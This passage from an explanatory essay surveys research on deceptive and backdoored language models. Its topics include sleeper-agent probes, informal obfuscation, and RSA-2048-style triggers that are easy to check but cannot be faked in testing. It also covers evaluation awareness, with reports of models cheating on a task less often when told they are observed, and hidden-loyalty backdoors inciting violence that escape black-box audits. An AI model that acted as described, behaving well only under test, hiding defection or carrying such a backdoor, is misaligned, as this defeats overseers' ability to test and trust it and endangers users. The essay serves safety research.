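ARC doubts that ordinary training with stochastic gradient descent would produce cryptographic obfuscation. Kaneko's experiment supports this doubt, since even an attacker who was trying to install the hard rule through training could not do it.

Some evidence also suggests that defection can be easy to detect from a model's activations. In 2024, Anthropic trained simple linear classifiers, known as probes, on the activations of its sleeper agents. It built the probes from generic pairs of statements, such as yes and no answers to "Are you doing something dangerous?", without using the trigger or the bad behaviour. The probes predicted, with an AUROC above 0.99, whether the model was about to misbehave. But Anthropic had trained these models to react to a trigger, and they may have done so by reflex. A model that decided to defect through its own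 reasoning might have different activations.

But a trained network can be hard to read even without cryptography, and ARC worries about this informal obfuscation. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) hypothesises that safety training can act as the adversary that the theorems assume. If training penalises the visible signs of a bad behaviour, the model might lose the signs and keep the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fits this idea, in which backdoors in sleeper agents became harder to detect after researchers trained the models against inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour.

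Better tools may overcome informal obfuscation, but it is a serious obstacle for now because developers have to use existing tools to decide whether to release their models.

### Training records in place of a key

An honest developer can keep a record of the data, the random numbers and the model at every stage of training, and ARC hopes this record can serve the same purpose as the attacker's key. Jacob Hilton of ARC concluded in a 2024 talk that a practical response is to examine the training data, and the model during training, to see when a backdoor is inserted.

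Khilar's method is a small-scale example of how this can help. It compares the model with its base model, which is an earlier stage of training, and an auditor who had only the finished weights could not make that comparison.

But a training record is much harder to use than a key. A key is a short string, and anyone who has it knows how to use it. A record of training a large model contains an enormous number of small weight changes, and if the model becomes deceptive, there may be no single change that caused it. ARC proposes a version of its game in which the defender can see all of the attacker's computation, to represent a developer watching its own training. ARC has not yet shown that an efficient defender would win this version.

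### Waiting for evidence that nobody can fake

A developer might try to provoke a deceptive model into misbehaving by showing it fake evidence that training is over. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes Paul Christiano's example of a model that this could not fool. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a challenge, and it is the product of two large primes that nobody had found when the essay appeared. Suppose a model behaves well until it sees the two primes. It can check them with one multiplication, but its developers can't produce them, so they can't trigger the bad behaviour in a test. The model could still misbehave years later if somebody published the primes and it read them.

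Like the signature backdoor, this one is unelicitable, but it needs no attacker and nobody holds a key. The model could not produce the trigger during training either. Estimating the trigger's probability from random inputs would be badly misleading. If both primes have 1,024 bits, a random number of that length has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰²² of being one of them, but the chance that the factors eventually become public may be high. According to the essay, the same difficulty arises with any condition that is easier to check than to fake. The date is a more ordinary example, if the training data contains a lot of text from the web.

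A model that misbehaves purely at random is easier to deal with. The essay calculates the risk for a model that has behaved well m times in testing and will run n times in use. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in use is

n / (m + n + 1)

After a million test runs without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and 50% over the next million. The formula behind these figures assumes that nothing in the model's input distinguishes testing from use, so it doesn't cover a model that misbehaves only when its input contains evidence that testing is over.

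For such models, the essay proposes that testers describe a trigger, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing it. An overseer would then estimate how likely such an input is to appear in use, and how likely the model is to misbehave if it receives one. The second estimate is difficult because the overseer has no such input to run the model on. Interpretability could help, because a researcher who found the multiplication check in the network could force its result to "correct" and watch what the model does next. But the researcher would have to find the check first, and it might be spread over many parts of the network.

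### How often models suspect a test

Current models often notice signs that they are being tested. Anthropic measured this for Claude Mythos 5.2 using tools that read the model's internal states during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. It criticises Anthropic for saying little about how this awareness changed what the model did.

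peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure such an effect in a task where models are tempted to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it did so in 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

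This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. A model that cheats less when observed also doesn't necessarily plan to behave well until training ends. But a deceptive model would need to tell tests from real use, and these results suggest that models are getting better at that.

### Insiders

Even an honest company can employ a dishonest engineer. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) study models with a hidden loyalty to a particular person. They trained three sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5 to encourage users to take extreme action, including violence, on behalf of one politician. The models do this only if the user already holds extreme views that would help that politician. The training data also included conversations in which the models had to refuse, because the user lacked such views or the conversation involved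 a different politician.

The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked the right views, and at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. On ordinary conversations, the models' outputs stayed very close to those of the original models.

Lamerton and Roger then audited these models and four variants with five kinds of prompt. One kind was a direct question about the model's loyalties, and another was the start of a confession for the model to continue. Auditors who did not know the politician's name found nothing in 3,150 attempts, even when they knew which views activated the loyalty. Knowing the name raised the success rate to at most 17% for any model and method. The audits relied only on the models' outputs, and Lamerton and Roger suggest that methods that examine the internals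 might do better.

Checking the training data was more useful. The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones and asked another language model to rate 100 random samples for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven samples got the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, three samples got the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. Two innocent conversations got the highest rating in each case, so 60,000 clean conversations might produce about 1,200 false alarms for somebody to read. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker could craft data that looks harmless to a monitor.

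An engineer who can choose the random numbers or edit the finished weights doesn't need to poison the data. This engineer has the powers that the theorems give to Snoogle, and can keep a key that coworkers never see. Kaneko's limit no longer applies, because the backdoor doesn't have to be introduced through the labels. With the method of Draguns et al., the engineer could give a language model a backdoor that no efficient test can trigger without the key. Coworkers who read the weights might still notice the extra circuits.

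The company's training record gives it an advantage over the bank only if the insider can't change it. If the same engineer picks the random seed, runs the training and keeps the logs, that engineer can falsify the record. It would be much harder for a single insider to plant a key unnoticed if several employees each contributed part of the seed, and a different team reran a sample of the training steps and compared the weights.
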